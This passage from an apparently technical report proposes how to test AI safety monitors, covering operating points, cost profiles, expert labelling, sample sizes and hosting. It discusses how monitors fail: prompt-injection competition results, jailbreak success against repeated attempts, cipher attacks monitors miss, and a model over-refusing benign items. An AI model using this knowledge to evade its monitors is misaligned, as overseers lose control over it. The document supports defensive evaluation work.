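The method worked in tests on mathematical errors and harmful conversations, and it raised alarms earlier than a more complex method. But the threshold cannot improve the underlying scores. The monitor caught nearly all harmful answers in one dataset when it used a detector trained for the task, but fewer than 80% when it used Llama Guard on multi-turn attacks.

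The guarantee assumes that calibration data and real traffic come from the same distribution. For false alarms, this assumption applies only to harmless traffic, so a new jailbreak does not invalidate the guarantee. Schirmer and colleagues offer a matching guarantee for misses, but an attacker can invalidate it by inventing a new method.

A change to the protected model can also make a threshold wrong. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes on public language models, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then replaced the model with an updated version. The false alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by half or more in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUC never moved by more than 0.0058, so a developer who checked only the AUC would have missed these changes.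 Re-setting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to its target in all nine comparisons of the first phase. Anthropic's newest classifier includes a probe of this general kind, so its threshold would need checking whenever the model changes.

### The five requirements

The table compares the main studies with the five requirements. "Default only" means that the tester used each monitor's built-in yes or no decision.

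| Study | Stated prior | Cost function | Hidden data | Committed thresholds | Realistic benign traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh and colleagues | No | No | No | Default only | No |
| Artificial Analysis | No | No | No | Default only | Partly |
| Yang and colleagues | No | No | No | Default only | No |
| Hu | A range | A range | No | Default only | No |
| Kang and colleagues | No | No | No | Default only | No |
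| Pramod and colleagues | No | No | No | In an added test | No |
| Cunningham and colleagues | No | No | Yes, but private | Mostly | Yes |

Several groups have reasons for leaving out the prior and the costs. Pramod and colleagues argue that an operator's capacity to review flags determines the acceptable false alarm rate, so they fix that rate and maximise detection. Artificial Analysis leaves the balance between misses and false alarms to be set for each product, much as the spam track's organisers left it to each user. A study could still publish costs for a few stated cases, as Hu does.

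A monitor's default rule for flagging is fixed before the test, but its developer did not choose it to suit the weights the test gives to misses and false alarms. Kang and colleagues avoided score-based measures because several commercial services return no scores, and because they saw no clear evidence that guard models' token probabilities are calibrated. A campaign could require entrants to supply scores, which a group testing other people's products cannot do. Cunningham and colleagues set most of their thresholds beforehand, to flag 0.1% of a public collection of real chats, but they tuned the weights of one set of combined classifiers on the same attacks they used to evaluate them.

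Open data let others check results and test new models on the same items, which is why Hu fixed and released the item list. Open data also allow contamination, where a model's training data overlap with the benchmark used to test it. Hu notes that WildGuard's training data overlap with the benchmark of the same name, and Artificial Analysis uses that benchmark's test set to score WildGuard and other models.

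The hardest requirement for outsiders to meet is realistic harmless traffic. ToxicChat's prompts are real, but they come from a 2023 demonstration chatbot. Anthropic's test used traffic that was current at the time, but no other company's monitor ran on the same conversations.

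## What the campaigns share, and a test protocol for monitors

The table compares six campaigns on five conditions. Four of the conditions make a detection test easier to run, and the fifth, an adversary who reacts, makes it harder. The table omits AITE, for which NIST has so far listed only one example model.

| Campaign | Settled definition of the target | Independent trials | Adversary who reacts | Data the host can hold | Sponsor with a use in mind |
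|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker recognition | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes, intelligence work |
| Face matching | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes, identity checks |
| Detection of photos and masks | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes, border gates and bank access |
| Spam filtering | Mostly | No | No | Only some of it | No |
| Intrusion detection | For attacks, but not for the unit to count | No | Slightly, in 1999 | Yes, because it was artificial | Yes, military networks |
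| NIST GenAI | Yes | Partly | Yes, between rounds | Yes | None stated |

Speaker and face recognition suit the format because whether two recordings or images come from the same person does not depend on how the answer will be used. The biometric campaigns have also lasted longest. NIST has tested speaker recognition since 1996, while the spam track ran for three years and the intrusion evaluations for two rounds. Six campaigns are too few to show that the others ended sooner because of the missing conditions, since funding and organisers' time also matter.

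An operating point is easier to choose when the sponsor has a use in mind. NIST could justify very low false alarm rates for intelligence searches, and it chose different operating points for border gates and bank access. The spam track and GenAI had no single use and relied mainly on the area under the ROC curve. But having a sponsor does not guarantee a clear goal. DARPA gave no reason for its 0.1% false alarm figure.

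GenAI is the only campaign whose opponents revise their work after each round. This is possible because their output is mostly harmless news text, which NIST can store and label by origin. Jailbreaks are harder to handle this way because a successful one produces a dangerous answer, and someone has to judge how dangerous it is.

Monitors do badly on nearly all of these conditions. Whether a request is harmful depends on a policy, so the target has no settled definition. Trials are not independent, because messages in a conversation build on one another and attackers reuse any jailbreak that works. Adversaries react within seconds. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that several leading models were rated good or very good in normal use on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, but that safety fell for every model tested against jailbreaks.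 The most useful test data are private conversations and dangerous instructions, and few hosts could hold either.

The exception is how flags are used. An operator knows whether a flag blocks a request or sends it to a reviewer, and a campaign could choose one or two such uses at the start.

### The task and the policy

A monitor can judge a single message, a conversation or the whole history of an account, and the choice changes the results. If a monitor flags 0.1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, it will flag about 6.6% of harmless conversations that last 68 messages. The true share would be lower because real errors cluster. For example, a conversation about drug doses may trigger the monitor repeatedly. Even so, a campaign that let each team choose its own unit of analysis would repeat the confusion over packets and connections in the intrusion evaluations.

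The conversation is the best main unit to score, since a decomposition attack can't be detected from any single message. The monitor would return a score after every message, without seeing later ones. The host could use the highest of these as the conversation's score, and could measure how early the monitor flagged the conversation by finding the message where the score first crossed the threshold. Simple input guards could still enter by scoring each prompt separately, but the host should rank them apart from monitors that also read answers or an agent's actions.

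Monitors need to look at whole accounts because a user can spread a harmful project over weeks of separate conversations. Testing this requires long histories from real users, which only the companies that serve them have. An account-level test is therefore better as an optional addition, run at those companies.

Each trial should come with a written policy, and the monitor should judge whether the conversation breaks it. A question about the lethal dose of a painkiller may be acceptable on a service for pharmacists and unacceptable on a homework helper for children. The host can use the same conversation in two trials, with policies that give it opposite labels. A monitor that ignores the policy will get one of the two wrong.

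The drawback is that many monitors cannot take a policy as input, because their developers built one in during training. A campaign could publish one core policy several months ahead, with labelled examples, so that developers could train on it. A second part of the test would use policies that no team had seen. The campaign should report results from the two parts separately, since the core policy tests detection and the unseen ones also test how well a monitor follows new instructions.

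NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), by contrast, is a draft method that organisations can use to design assessments for their own needs. An operator with an unusual policy may well prefer its own test, but results from different tests cannot be used to rank monitors.

### Labels from several experts

DualChem, a benchmark of chemistry questions that could serve either research or misuse, is a useful model for involving experts. Scale AI built it under a research agreement with NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose chemistry as the subject and that Scale keeps the questions private.

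According to *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026), chemistry experts, most with advanced degrees, wrote the 600 questions. Reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked each question before Scale included it, and government specialists helped set the scope and categories. Help from a language model raised the scores of people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry from about 32% to about 48%, which suggests that the questions are more than harmless theory.

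DualChem tests language models, not monitors, but it found that models' ratings of how serious a dual-use scenario was agreed only weakly with those of experts. A host should therefore not leave the labelling of such items to a language model, although this would be much cheaper. Sehwag gives no figure for how well the experts agreed with one another, so it is hard to tell how much of the weak agreement is due to poor judgement by the models and how much to questions on which chemists also differ.

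A campaign for monitors should publish that figure. Five experts could label each conversation independently under the supplied policy, and a label would stand if at least four of them agreed. All other conversations would count as borderline. If each expert wrongly judges 5% of harmless conversations to be harmful, and their errors are independent, the four-out-of-five rule would mislabel about 0.003% of harmless conversations as targets. A simple majority rule would mislabel about 0.12%, which is too many for measuring a false alarm rate of 0.01%. However, the stricter rule would make about 2.3% of harmless conversations borderline. Experts with similar training also tend to make the same mistakes, so these error rates are underestimates.

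Borderline conversations should stay out of the main score, but the host should publish how often each monitor flags them. Dropping them entirely would make the test easier than real use, and nobody could see by how much.

Five experts cannot read hundreds of thousands of ordinary conversations, so the host could adapt the spam track's method and have people read only those that at least one monitor flags. They should also read a random sample of the rest to estimate how many harmful conversations every monitor missed.

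### Harmless traffic

Companies that hold realistic harmless conversations cannot freely share them, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, legal disputes and relatives. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for sharing personal data and cannot freely reuse it for an unrelated purpose. The law does not apply to truly anonymous data, but a long conversation can identify its writer even with all the names removed. In the United States, the rules vary by state and sector, and companies must also keep the promises in their privacy policies. Commercial secrecy is another obstacle, because the conversations reveal what customers use a product for.

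The campaign could instead send the monitors to the data, as the spam track did, and have a company run them on a recent sample of its conversations. Anthropic already ran its own classifiers on a month of real traffic without blocking anything, so this is technically feasible.

The company would be running its competitors' software, and it could copy an unreleased monitor or tune its own on the test conversations. The host could reduce these risks by sending its own staff to run the test and by drawing the sample only after submissions close. It should also exclude the company's monitor from the ranking on the company's own traffic. Someone would still have to pay for the computing, which costs much more for guard models than it did for spam filters. The host's staff also could not check the company's labels unless they were allowed to read some of the conversations.

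Donated conversations are easier to obtain, but volunteers will probably hold back the sensitive ones, which a monitor is most likely to flag by mistake. Donations would be more useful as development data, which the host could publish, than as the test itself.

Even a large random sample of real traffic will contain few questions from toxicologists or security researchers. A separate set of harmless but suspicious-looking conversations, written by people in such jobs, would show how a monitor treats these users. The host should report the false alarm rate on this set separately, since mixing the set with ordinary traffic would produce a rate that applies to no real service.

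### Who may hold dangerous material

Testing an output guard requires harmful answers, and some of these, such as working instructions for a nerve agent, remain dangerous in a test set. Prompts without answers are less dangerous, and private organisations already hold many of them. MLCommons' *Continuous prompt stewardship* (2026) reports that AILuminate has 24,000 human-written prompts in 12 hazard categories. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, reports on chemical and biological misuse in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and keeps the test items private.

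Most targets, such as fraud and harassment, need no more protection than other sequestered data. For weapons, experts could falsify the critical steps in each answer before it enters the test set. But a monitor might score false instructions differently from real ones, so someone would have to compare its scores on the false answers with its scores on a small set of real ones in a secure facility.

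NIST promises in its *AITE FAQ* to protect submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for material that is sensitive but not secret. NIST also lists sufficient security for such data as a long-term aim of AITE, so it is unclear how much of this data AITE could accept today. This level of protection would suit most cybersecurity and fraud items, but probably not working instructions for a weapon.

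A research centre that already does secret work for the government could hold those. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes such centres as outside assessors for the government's tests of models' cyber abilities. The centres have secure premises and experienced staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. One suggested centre is MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which ran the intrusion evaluations.

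### Submitting a monitor

The host can run monitors with downloadable weights offline in submitted containers, as NIST plans to do for GenAI. Companies that trust the host could submit private monitors the same way. When a monitor crashes or times out, some services let the message through and others block it, so the host should score these failures according to the use it has chosen.

Some companies offer their monitors only as an online service. Excluding these monitors would leave products that operators can buy out of the results. NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference*, a template from its programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI, could help because it covers access credentials as well as software. With credentials, the host can test a monitor that stays on its owner's machines.

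The owner then receives every test item, so the host should send only items it plans to retire, and never private conversations or weapons material. The owner would have to keep the monitor unchanged during the test and return its scores as well as its decisions. The host should rank these monitors separately because it would test them on different items.

Probes need a different arrangement because each one works only with the model it was built for. The host could choose an open model, run it on the test conversations and let teams submit probes for it. This would compare methods of building probes but not show how well any company's own probe works.

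### A separate track for attackers

To test monitors against people who study them, a campaign needs attackers who can query the submitted monitors. It should exclude their results from the main detection cost, because the miss rate they produce depends on their skill and persistence as well as on the monitor, and so does not estimate the share of ordinary harmful traffic the monitor would miss.

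Gray Swan hosted a competition on agent hijacking, also called prompt injection, that offers a design to build on. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* explains that the centre, which is part of NIST, contributed to the method of analysis and receives data from the event.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people attacked 13 language models about 272,000 times and succeeded 8,648 times. Every model failed at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both.

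Several features would work well in a test of monitors. The platform hid the models' names and shuffled them for each participant, so a model's reputation could not attract or deter attackers. In most scenarios, a program checked that the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model checked that its reply to the user concealed the attack. The organisers also controlled who received the successful attacks. They published 95 that worked on one open model but on none of the closed ones. Developers received the attacks on their own models and on open ones, and the British and American government institutes received the full set.

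The measure of success is the weak point, because participants could switch freely between models and scenarios, and a few skilled people had a large influence on the results. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the success rates as levels of security in real use. They still think the ranking reflects differences between the models, because most models faced about 130 to 160 attackers each.

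The success rate per attempt also understates the danger from an attacker who keeps trying. The table shows the probability of at least one success across repeated attempts, assuming each attempt is independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Success rate per attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 100 attempts | Within 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

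The chance that a real attempt succeeds varies with the model and the scenario. In 24 of the 37 scored scenarios, nobody beat Claude Opus 4.5, while Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in every one. A campaign should therefore measure directly how much effort an attack takes. Each attacking team would get the same budget, such as 500 queries per monitor for each harmful goal on a fixed list, and would see only whether the system had answered or blocked the request. The host would count the queries up to the first success and publish the share of attempts on a goal that succeeded within 10, 100 and 500 queries. Teams that used up the budget without succeeding would count as needing more than 500.

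An attack should count as a success only if the request gets past the monitor, the model gives a harmful answer, and both happen again when the host repeats the attack. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same model and found that many failed, which is why repetition matters.

Existing rankings use other measures of effort. Gray Swan reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a safeguard, which for chemical misuse is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks models by the money an attacker would need to break their safeguards reliably. This sum includes the expense of computing and labour as well as queries, but it is harder to measure consistently.

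Successes also differ in importance. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to grade jailbreaks by what they enable, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. The host could publish such grades alongside the query counts.

A query budget does little to limit attackers who can download the monitor, because they can practise on their own copy and use a single query for the finished attack. The host should allow this for open monitors, since real attackers will do it, and should list the results separately from those for private monitors.

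Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from the competition on the other models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model, while attacks that had beaten the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. If monitors behave similarly, a test set built from attacks on weak monitors would make strong ones look safer than they are. The host should therefore collect most of its attacks for the next fixed test set from those that beat the strongest entries.

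Repeating such an event is practical. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds of the hijacking competition from late 2025 to August 2026.

### Choosing a host

Four organisations or programmes could plausibly run a campaign for monitors.

| Possible host | Independence | Access to data | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AITE | Government programme that sells no products | Private data sets from volunteers | Scores under each model's name |
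| CAISSI | Government centre with growing ties to the White House | Government specialists and agreements with companies | Has stopped releasing its model safety reports |
| UK AI Security Institute | British government body | Full attack data from the hijacking competition | Co-author of the competition's published results |
| MLCommons | Non-profit that relies on sponsors | Its own large set of prompts | Public safety ratings |

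AITE is the closest match to the campaign format, and NIST describes it as a neutral third party. But none of its three current tests involves an adversary. It is accepting few new tests for now and will choose them partly by how easy they are to add. A test with several policies, expert panels and live attackers would not be easy to add.

CAISSI has more relevant experience, from DualChem and the hijacking competition, but is in a weak position. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, the centre has no permanent director and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a news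 report that three senior officials would move to the White House.

The Associated Press also reported that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research. This is too sweeping, because later in November the centre released a draft for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI.) But the draft gives guidance on methods, while the missing publications are reports on how safely particular systems perform, the kind of results that a campaign has to publish.

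The government's own testing framework shows what a campaign should avoid. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists criticises this arrangement because no outsider can catch errors. In August the White House announced that it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. It did not disclose the document, the metrics or the starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

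The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the text of the White House framework in September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). At the end of October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*). It refused despite a September agreement with the non-profit (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Secrecy can be reasonable for test items that would help attackers, but NIST's campaigns published their rules and metrics while keeping the items secret. Because CAISSI has a role in the White House framework, companies might find it hard to separate a voluntary campaign from the government's decisions about their models.

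The UK AI Security Institute is a strong candidate for the attacker track because it has a larger budget and co-sponsored the hijacking competition. It is less suitable for the rest of the test. American companies may not want to send customers' conversations abroad, and the US government may not share weapons material with a foreign host for a test open to companies from many countries.

An industry consortium might get traffic more easily, because the companies that hold it could join. MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* describes an organisation with the US tax status used by trade associations, and invites funding and contributions to its working groups. The same companies would then help pay for a ranking of their own monitors. They also face little pressure to accept a stricter host. In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety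 pact with President Trump that calls for external auditors. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and need not publish the findings.

The most workable arrangement would be for AITE to run the main test on submitted containers, a secure research centre to hold the weapons material, and the UK institute to run the attacker track with a company such as Gray Swan. AITE could still face political pressure, because the head of NIST is also CAISSI's acting director. The published plan should therefore fix a release date for all results before any team submits a monitor. A second host should keep a copy of the less sensitive test data so the campaign could continue if NIST suspended its tests, as it did with face recognition in 2025.

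## Scoring monitors: operating points, costs, calibration and sample size

Once a host has monitors, conversations and labels, it has to decide how many wrongly blocked users are as bad as one missed attack. An example with invented figures shows how much this choice matters. A service handles 10 million exchanges, each a user's request and the model's reply, and one in 100,000 is harmful. The operator blocks every exchange the monitor flags and considers a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

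With these values, β, the weight on false alarms in NIST's normalised cost, is about 100. A calibrated monitor should therefore flag every exchange whose log-likelihood ratio is at least 4.6.

### One harmful exchange in 100,000

Suppose the monitor misses 10% of harmful exchanges and flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It catches 90 of the 100 harmful exchanges and blocks about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. Its normalised cost is 0.10 + 100 × 0.001 = 0.20. If each miss counts as 1,000 false alarms, the ten misses and the wrongful blocks together equal about 20,000 false alarms, a fifth of the 100,000 for running no monitor.

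A precision below 1% follows from the chosen costs and does not by itself mean that the monitor has failed. An exchange right at the threshold has a likelihood ratio of 100, which makes the odds that it is harmful one to 1,000. An operator who considers a miss as bad as 1,000 false alarms should therefore be indifferent about blocking it. Anyone who thinks it absurd to block an exchange that is 99.9% likely to be harmless disagrees with the cost ratio.

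At a false alarm rate of 10%, the limit that Pramod and colleagues used, the monitor would block a million harmless exchanges. Even if it caught every attack, its cost would be at least 10, ten times the cost of flagging nothing. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) reports that Granite Guardian caught 95.2% of attacks in a jailbreak test set but flagged 64.5% of benign prompts, which gives a cost of about 65 at a β of 100. Its false alarm rate on ordinary traffic could be far lower, since benign prompts in a jailbreak test may resemble attacks.

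If a miss instead counts as much as a million false alarms, β falls to 0.1 and flagging everything becomes better than flagging nothing. Flagging nothing counts as 100 million false alarms, while flagging everything counts as about 10 million. The example monitor does slightly worse than flagging everything, because its ten misses alone count as 10 million false alarms. An operator who believed these figures should close the service or find a monitor with far fewer misses.

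A less drastic option is to apply the higher cost only to dangerous subjects. If all the exchanges that could do such harm fall within 1% of the traffic, blocking that 1% causes about 100,000 false alarms, compared with 10 million from blocking everything.

Whether a miss should count as much as 1,000 false alarms or a million is a policy decision. No experiment can settle it, because it depends on how much harm a society will accept in return for a useful service. The host should consult operators, users and people who study the harms, then publish the values it chooses, with its reasons, before any team submits a monitor.

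### Three published profiles

One set of costs cannot fit every use, so the host could publish three. The values below are proposals to argue over.

| Profile | Effect of a flag | Assumed share of harmful exchanges | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | β | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic blocking | Stops the exchange | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 4.6 |
| Human review | Sends the exchange to a reviewer | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 2.3 |
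| Catastrophic misuse | Stops the exchange | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 0 |

The first two profiles concern the same harm, but their cost ratios differ because the second assumes that an unnecessary review does a tenth of the damage of a wrongful block. An operator may need both profiles at once. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives the example of an application that automatically blocks a cyber-abuse prompt flagged with high confidence but sends a less certain case of regulated advice to a reviewer or a larger classifier.

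Three invented monitors show how the profiles change the ranking. The middle one is the monitor from the worked example.

| Monitor | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Automatic blocking | Human review | Catastrophic misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 15% | 0.01% | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Middle | 10% | 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Loose | 2% | 2% | 2.02 | 0.22 | 0.04 |

Each monitor scores best on one profile, and the one that scores best for catastrophic misuse is worse than no monitor for automatic blocking. The host should also publish the number of flags per 10 million exchanges, because reviewers' time is limited regardless of which monitor scores best on the cost function. Out of 10 million exchanges, the middle monitor would send reviewers about 10,000 and the loose one about 200,000.

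### How many exchanges the test needs

Under Doddington's rule, a test needs to produce at least 30 errors of each kind. Measuring the middle monitor's false alarm rate of 0.1% therefore takes 30,000 independent harmless exchanges, and measuring the strict monitor's 0.01% takes 300,000. Measuring a 10% miss rate takes 300 independent harmful exchanges, and measuring a 2% miss rate takes 1,500.

Even a test of this size gives only a rough estimate of the cost. With 30 errors of each kind, each of the middle monitor's error rates is uncertain by about 30%. Each rate contributes 0.10 to the cost under automatic blocking, so the total is about 0.20 ± 0.04. Two monitors that score 0.18 and 0.20 could easily be equally good, although running both on the same exchanges makes the difference easier to measure.

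Current benchmarks are much smaller than this. Pramod and colleagues used 525 harmless conversations to score monitors for decomposition attacks. A monitor with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce an average of about 0.5 false alarms on that set.

A test set on weapons may never include 300 harmful exchanges. If a monitor catches all 30 in a smaller set, its true miss rate could still be as high as 9.5% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). For a set this small, the host should report the number missed and the upper limit, but not the observed miss rate as a percentage, which would suggest too much precision.

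An operator may also want assurance that a monitor's true miss rate is below some limit, and a measured rate just under the limit isn't enough to provide it. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) use an exact binomial bound for this in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses no more than 10% of attacks, a tester with 300 attacks can allow at most 21 misses (7%).

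The bound becomes stricter if the developer has tried several versions, since one of them may pass by luck. Jawad and colleagues turn a general-purpose model into a monitor by writing it a system prompt (standing instructions). They test several prompts on attacks not used in writing them, and divide the permitted chance of error by the number of prompts. With 20 prompts and 300 attacks, each prompt may miss at most 15 attacks. Of the prompts that pass, the method picks the one that blocks the fewest harmless requests. The chosen monitors stayed within their limits on further test data from four data sets. As with other statistical limits on misses, a new jailbreak can invalidate the guarantee.

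### Attacks come in families

All these counts assume that exchanges are independent, but harmful exchanges rarely are. An attacker who finds that a monitor misses requests written in a cipher can send hundreds of them. If the monitor misses them all because it can't read the cipher, the tester learns almost nothing new after the first miss.

Suppose the 300 harmful exchanges consist of 30 attack families with ten variants each, and the monitor misses every variant in three families. Its miss rate is 10%. Treating the exchanges as independent gives a 90% interval of about 7% to 13%. But all ten variants in each family had the same result, so there are effectively only 30 tests, and an interval that reflects this runs from about 3% to 20%.

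Results for variants in the same family usually don't agree perfectly. If the correlation between any two of them is 0.5, the 300 exchanges carry about as much information as 55 independent ones. The formula is n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where n is the number of exchanges, k the number of variants per family and ρ the correlation.

The host can avoid estimating the correlation by resampling whole families. It draws 30 families at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, and keeps all ten variants of each family drawn. It calculates the miss rate, repeats the process a few thousand times, and takes the middle 90% of the results as the interval. For harmless traffic, the host can resample users instead of families, because one toxicologist may trigger the monitor every day. *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of screening for dangerous biological sequences, reports intervals from this kind of cluster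 resampling.

Pramod and colleagues also resampled, but by conversation. Each of their harder decomposition attacks is a version of an ordinary one, but they resampled the two sets separately. Their intervals therefore treat two versions of the same attack as independent and are probably somewhat too narrow. They chose the threshold again in each resample, which is good practice. For one monitor, 12% of the resamples had no threshold that kept false alarms within 10%, a weakness that can't be seen from its single headline figure.

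The host has to decide what counts as a family of attacks. Two attacks may use the same cipher for different harmful goals, or pursue the same goal with different techniques. Grouping by technique is the better default for jailbreaks, because a monitor that misses a technique will probably miss it again when the goal changes. To keep hundreds of variants of one technique from dominating the miss rate, the host could calculate a rate for each family and average those rates, much as Sadjadi and colleagues averaged NIST's 2021 costs over groups of speaker trials of very different sizes.

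### Monitors that give only a verdict

NIST can require speaker recognition teams to submit log-likelihood ratios because the teams build their own systems. Many monitors return only a yes or no, or a severity level. Jawad and colleagues note that some hosted language models do not provide the token probabilities a developer could use to build a finer score.

A verdict can still have a likelihood ratio. The middle monitor flags 90% of harmful exchanges and 0.1% of harmless ones, so a flag is 900 times as probable for a harmful exchange as for a harmless one, and the absence of a flag is about a tenth as probable. An operator should follow the verdict if β lies between 0.1 and 900. Above 900 it is better to flag nothing, and below 0.1 to flag everything, which is why the monitor failed when one miss counted as much as a million false alarms.

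The campaign could therefore require each team to declare, before the test, a ratio for every output its monitor can give. Teams would estimate these ratios from development data. Suppose the middle monitor reports four severity levels.

| Level | Share of harmful exchanges | Share of harmless exchanges | Likelihood ratio | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 0.01% | 7,000 | 8.9 |
| Medium | 20% | 0.09% | 222 | 5.4 |
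| Low | 5% | 2.9% | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| None | 5% | 97% | 0.05 | −3.0 |

For automatic blocking and human review, the host would flag the medium and high levels, giving the same miss rate of 10% and false alarm rate of 0.1% as before. For catastrophic misuse, it would also flag the low level, which would lower the cost from 0.10 to 0.08. If the team had wrongly declared a ratio of 50 for the medium level, the host would not block those exchanges, and the cost under automatic blocking would rise from 0.20 to 0.31. The difference of 0.11 would be the team's calibration loss.

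Teams would need jailbreaks in their development data as well as plain harmful requests. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested nine guard models that are now fairly old, and found them overconfident in general and badly calibrated under jailbreak attacks.

Declared ratios cannot make up for a scale that is too coarse. In tests by Pramod and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated suspicion in whole numbers from 1 to 10. When it judged the whole conversation, a threshold of 9 flagged 13.7% of harmless conversations, while a threshold of 10 flagged none but caught only 55% of harmful ones. No threshold between the two was available. Averaging five ratings from the same model gives a finer scale at five times the output cost. Even with averaging, five of six main results for monitors built on Gemma 4 had no usable threshold at a false alarm limit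 of 2%. Under automatic blocking, even a false alarm rate just above 1% makes a monitor worse than having none.

Pramod and colleagues also suggest counting how many different scores a monitor produces, which the host can do without labels. One wrongly configured model used up its output allowance before giving a rating, and the software recorded the lowest score. The number of distinct scores fell from 303 to 10, and the AUC fell from 0.967 to 0.500.

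A general-purpose model used as a monitor may also refuse to judge. In *BioFirewall*, Claude Opus 4.8 declined to engage with 76% of toxin sequences and 7% of benign ones. Counting refusals as flags instead of leaving them out raised the share of toxins detected about tenfold. The host should decide in advance how to score refusals, and the safer choice is to count them as flags on both harmful and harmless items. Leaving them out would let a monitor avoid being scored on the items it finds hardest. However, counting them as flags would turn a 7% refusal rate on benign items into a 7% false alarm rate, which gives a cost of about 7 under automatic blocking.

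### Scoring the monitor and the model together

A monitor that misses a harmful request does no damage if the model then refuses it. The same applies to voice security. A bank that recognises customers by voice uses a speaker verifier, which an attacker may fool with a recording or synthetic speech. A spoofing detector in front of the verifier is meant to stop such audio, but a spoof it misses does no damage if the verifier rejects it. Researchers have compared these detectors since 2015 in the ASVspoof challenges.

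The first two ASVspoof challenges, in 2015 and 2017, scored the spoofing detector alone by its equal error rate. *t-DCF* (2018) proposed a tandem detection cost function that scores the detector and the speaker verification system together. This measure could rank systems differently from the equal error rate, depending on how common the organisers assumed attacks to be. The 2019 challenge adopted it as the main metric.

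Kinnunen, Delgado and colleagues (2020), in *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification*, explain the function with three kinds of caller: customers, casual impostors who use their own voices, and spoofers. The pair should admit only customers. Let d be the share of genuine speech that the detector rejects and s the share of spoofs that it passes. Let v, i and w be the shares of customers rejected, impostors accepted and spoofs accepted by the verifier. The average cost per call is

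C_reject · π_customer · [d + (1 − d)v] + C_impostor · π_impostor · (1 − d)i + C_spoof · π_spoof · s · w,

where each C is the cost of an error and each π is the assumed share of calls. A customer suffers if either part rejects the call. A spoof does damage only if both parts accept it, hence the product s · w. In the published banking example, admitting an impostor or a spoofer costs ten times as much as turning a customer away, and spoofs make up 1% or 5% of calls.

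The organisers of the 2019 challenge gave every team the same fixed verifier, so that teams could work on detectors alone. With the verifier fixed, the function reduces to a constant plus a weighted sum of the detector's two error rates. The constant is the verifier's cost, which no detector can remove. The weight on missed spoofs is proportional to w, so those misses count less when the verifier already rejects most spoofs.

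The same reasoning fits a monitor in front of a model that may refuse. Let m and f be the monitor's miss and false alarm rates, a the share of harmful requests that the model would answer harmfully, and r the share of harmless requests that it would refuse. If a model with no monitor that answers every request has a cost of 1, the cost of the pair is

m · a + β · [f + (1 − f)r].

The table applies this to the middle monitor with a β of 100 and a model that wrongly refuses 0.1% of harmless requests.

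| System | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests stopped | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that answers 20% of harmful requests, alone | 20% | 0.1% | 0.30 |
| The same model with the monitor | 2% | 0.2% | 0.22 |
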